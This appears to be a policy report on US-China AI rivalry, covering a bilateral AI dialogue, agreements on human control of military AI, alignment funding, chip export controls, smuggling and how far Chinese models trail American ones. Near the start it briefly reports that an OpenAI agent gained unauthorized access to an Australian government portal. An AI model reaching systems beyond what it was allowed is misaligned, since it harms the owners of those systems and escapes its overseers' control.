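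The channel could still prevent a serious mistake. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, officials there might take it for an American attack. A Tsinghua specialist cited by the newsletter aisafetychina warned of this confusion between malfunction and attack. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and preferred narrow projects such as incident channels, joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing.

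A channel of this kind makes an accident less likely to start a conflict, but it does little to slow the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states that each fear losing control will pause only if each expects the other to. A government can't learn from an alert about a runaway agent whether its rival is slowing down, unless officials also learn to trust each other by using the channel.

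The governments also disagree about where the talks might lead. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the talks but said they must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing had proposed a world organization for AI, and a year later Washington asked the G20 not to govern AI.

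### Has the dialogue met?

The September texts promised a "next" exchange, which suggests both sides counted the talks the weekend before the summit as the first. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those talks, held as part of trade consultations, as candid and constructive.

The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government promised it "in" November. On November 10, Bessent told a dinner in New York that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (Phoenix,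 2026), he called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture, but only Bessent gave specific plans for AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred during the interview first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to not launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A rule limited to launching major operations would allow a drone to choose a target alone once a commander had started the operation, whereas a rule about any military decision would require a human to be involved in that choice.

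The agreement is broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented. The only source for it is one American official, who did not define "major" or "involved" or explain how either side would check. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

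His account mentions no separate session of the dialogue. The November round may have taken place quietly, or the presidents' meeting may have replaced it. Either way, neither government has announced shared testing methods or a working incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting this year. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce there.

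### The record against Karnofsky's advice

Karnofsky asked governments not to increase research on making AI more capable. The Genesis Mission directly increases such research, and China's AI Plus policy does so for science. But both governments have also held talks with rivals, which goes beyond his 2023 list.

Both governments have made some progress in building AI expertise. A company's offer of 30 days' access is of little use unless the government has enough people who know what to look for. Biden's order started a hiring drive that had brought more than 200 AI specialists into the federal government by July 2024, though many were hired to help agencies use AI rather than assess its dangers. Biden also founded the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it as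 the main office for testing advanced models. China's nearest counterpart, the AI Safety and Development Association, was created in February 2025 and is a network of existing universities and institutes.

The officials negotiating on AI know how to bargain with China, but they will need others to tell them which safety tests are worth sharing. Bessent runs the Treasury, and the September talks on AI took place between trade teams. According to Fudan University's account, he took on the negotiating role partly because David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, stepped back in March 2026.

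Funding for alignment research has grown from almost zero but remains very small. In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a $20 million program on the safety of learning systems, partly funded by Karnofsky's former foundation, Open Philanthropy. Even if spent in one year, the full $20 million would have been about 0.2 percent of the combined annual spending of the NSF and DARPA. The 2025 action plan recommended a DARPA program on interpreting and controlling AI but did not specify a budget.

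The US government has done more about security and intelligence, where the same measures can serve both caution and competition. In October 2024, Biden made foreign spying on American AI companies a top intelligence priority. Trump's action plan directed agencies to gather and share intelligence on advanced AI projects abroad, which was Karnofsky's main practical proposal. In the weeks before the Beijing summit, Kratsios accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models by training on their outputs, and called for agencies and companies to share intelligence about the campaigns. None of these documents requires companies to protect their models against the most capable hackers, a requirement Karnofsky had suggested governments might impose.

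## Have export controls slowed the race or fed it?

American export controls cover the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Since November 2026, they have also restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent from data centers in other countries. Developers need computing power to train models, run experiments and serve customers, so a country that is short of it should fall behind.

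The growth rate of the largest training runs, which Sevilla and Roldán (2024) measured in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, gives a rough estimate of the delay. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 1.5 years (log 10 / log 4.5) to reach the leader's present level, if its own compute grows as fast. Better methods can make up for some of the missing chips and shorten the delay.

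### Four years of rules and reversals

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licenses to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. It also restricted chipmaking machines and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories. Nvidia lowered the data exchange speed of its best chips and kept selling them to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these modified chips.

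In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the data-speed test, which ended those sales. It also extended the rules on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Netherlands and Japan, which also have essential toolmakers, added restrictions that year. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly enough that it was legal at the time but runs trained models well.

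On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the diffusion rule. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and restricted exports of the weights of closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). An exception let companies still ship chips to 18 allies and partners. In May, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

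The Trump administration also reversed itself on Nvidia's H20 chip, stopping sales to China in April 2025 and agreeing in July to license them. In August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. That December, Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. The license terms, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, capped shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits.

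The limits of November 16, 2026 deal mainly with rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, confirmed in May that exporters needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a foreign owner. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries must now identify their users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sellers also need new licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the licenses.

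### What people want from the controls

Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. Bessent also defends the controls as a way to keep that lead. Representative Michael Lawler, whose bill to extend the controls to remote access has passed the House, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions.

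In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei supported chip controls partly because, he argued, denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a "buffer" of perhaps a few years, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Karnofsky's hope that a country far ahead could offer its rival a deal also depends on such a lead.

Critics think the controls make the race worse. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) that American restrictions encourage China to develop its own technology and make cooperation harder. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, was concerned about Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. He argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that China has more reason to leave Taiwan alone if it also depends on TSMC's factories. Nvidia's co-founder,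 Jensen Huang, objected on commercial grounds, saying in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

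Other estimates vary. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that David Sacks put China three to six months behind in 2025, while the Commerce Department this year put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the performance gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over a year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in April, up slightly from 1.7 percent in February 2025. These percentages depend on the choice of tests, so combining them into one trend makes little sense.

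Models whose weights anyone can download give another indication, because the best of them is Chinese. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3.

The gap can be much larger for particular skills. In July, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on cyberattack tasks run by British and American government testers, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three months later, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test, up from 33 percent for K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

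The controls may have slowed China, but they have not given the United States a lead of several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, about one sixteenth as many. By the formula above, a shortfall that large should put a model about 22 months behind. Kimi K2 Thinking appeared in November 2025 and scored 145 on Epoch's index, which OpenAI's o4-mini had reached about seven months earlier, in April.

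More efficient methods probably explain part of the difference, and copying may explain some of it too. In September, the US government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously training their models on the outputs of American ones. The Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation in April "baseless". If Chinese developers can do this well with so few chips, they would probably do better with more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. The controls have therefore most likely delayed Chinese developers by months, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

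### Chips made, smuggled and refused

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15 percent. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners disclose little.

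Chinese factories are far from closing that gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, projected that Huawei's chips would provide 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia would grow faster. Controls on chipmaking machines probably explain much of the shortfall. The Dutch company ASML has never shipped China the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei has also relied on foreign factories. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Huawei dies, the pieces of silicon at the core of a chip, for companies that hid their links to Huawei.

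Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling. If the middle estimate is about right, China received more than two thirds as many smuggled chips in 2024 as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, and many of the smuggled chips were better.

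US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, ABC News reported. The limits on rented computing power came 17 months later. On December 3, Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

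Legal sales have been small, though Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than their government let them have. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was considering allowing 200,000, less than half of what the companies had asked for. Bessent gave a different explanation in November, saying there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" because China was building its own chips and was "probably many years behind".

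AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that by November about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each by then. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of the US-approved chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

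### What China would have done anyway

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014, and a year later its planners aimed to meet 70 percent of the country's chip needs from domestic production by 2025, a target they missed badly. By 2022, American restrictions on the telecom companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 had shown Beijing how vulnerable it was.

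The controls had a larger effect on the companies that buy chips. Before 2022, Chinese AI developers could have bought Huawei's chips but mostly chose Nvidia's. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips fell from 95 percent to zero by October 2025. The controls brought Huawei customers that years of subsidies had not attracted. In May 2024, Beijing also launched a third round of its chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds combined, though some of that money would probably have come without the controls.

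Graylin and Triolo are therefore right that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers, though the machinery controls also limited what those companies could make. Selling chips freely might have kept China dependent in 2022, as Thompson wanted, but lifting the chip controls now would probably not restore that dependence. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed it again in 2025, and by 2026 it was holding back most of the H200s, even though Chinese companies wanted them.

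### Retaliation

Chinese controls have sometimes followed American ones within days. On December 2, 2024, the Biden administration restricted more chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

In April 2025, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare-earth elements, which go into magnets for motors and weapons. In late September, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Ten days later, Beijing announced much broader rare-earth rules, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, each government suspended its new rules for a year. China kept the April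 licensing, so it could still slow supplies.

China has since proposed controls on AI itself. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

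The ministry said one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. Beijing could use the powers in the draft to stop a dangerous model from spreading, but also to keep a valuable one from rivals.

American officials also worry about provoking Beijing. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed limits on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. But Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the new limits came out, so chip controls have not made talks impossible.

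Export controls have clearly fed a contest over supply chains and strengthened China's drive to make its own chips. There is much less evidence that they have led Chinese developers to take greater risks with safety.

### Has anyone spent the lead on safety?

Amodei's argument holds only if the leader uses its extra time for caution, and the US government has spent very little of that time on it. Trump delayed even a voluntary testing order in May to protect the lead, and in September he rejected calls for stricter rules. Under the final order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days of testing, about a seventh of the average seven-month gap in Epoch AI's index.

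Some companies have been more careful. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, though it went on developing stronger models. Moonshot, which is behind, removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5 percent to the published 81. Evidently a company can give up some performance for safety even while trying to catch up, and being ahead doesn't guarantee that it will.

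A national lead also doesn't give any single American company much room to slow down. If OpenAI paused for six months, Anthropic or Google would probably overtake it long before Moonshot did. To use the lead for safety, the government would have to make all the leading American companies slow down together. Export controls do not do this, because they restrict only foreign buyers. A later administration could still use the lead to slow development, but it would have to act before the gap closed.

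### Could Washington trade the controls for an agreement?

Washington has already traded chip controls for things unrelated to AI safety. Lutnick said in July 2025 that resuming H20 sales to China was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. Suspending the ownership rule that autumn helped bring relief from China's broader restrictions, and the H200 sales came with a 25 percent payment to the US government. These deals suggest that the controls are negotiable, despite their national security purpose. They also mean that an AI safety agreement would have to compete with minerals and revenue for the same concessions.

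Washington would probably have to offer something better than the H200, since Beijing is holding back most H200s. It could offer newer chips or the machines that make them. Chips are the safer concession because the United States could deliver them in batches and stop if China broke the agreement. Once China had the machines, it could go on using them to make chips, although it would still need foreign parts and servicing.

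Inspectors would also need to know where large numbers of chips were and what they were being used for. This is easier when a few companies make nearly all the chips and can build in ways to check their location. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track exported chips, but their aim is to enforce the export controls. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. The regulators might accept similar checks under an agreement that also covered American data centers. The checks would have to cover Huawei's chips as well, and each year that China makes more of its own chips, Nvidia's records will account for less of China's compute.

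China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its side of the bargain. In 2025, Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months. Smaller exchanges, such as one shipment of chips for one round of inspections, would risk less, and the next shipment would depend on the results. Neither government has publicly proposed such an exchange.
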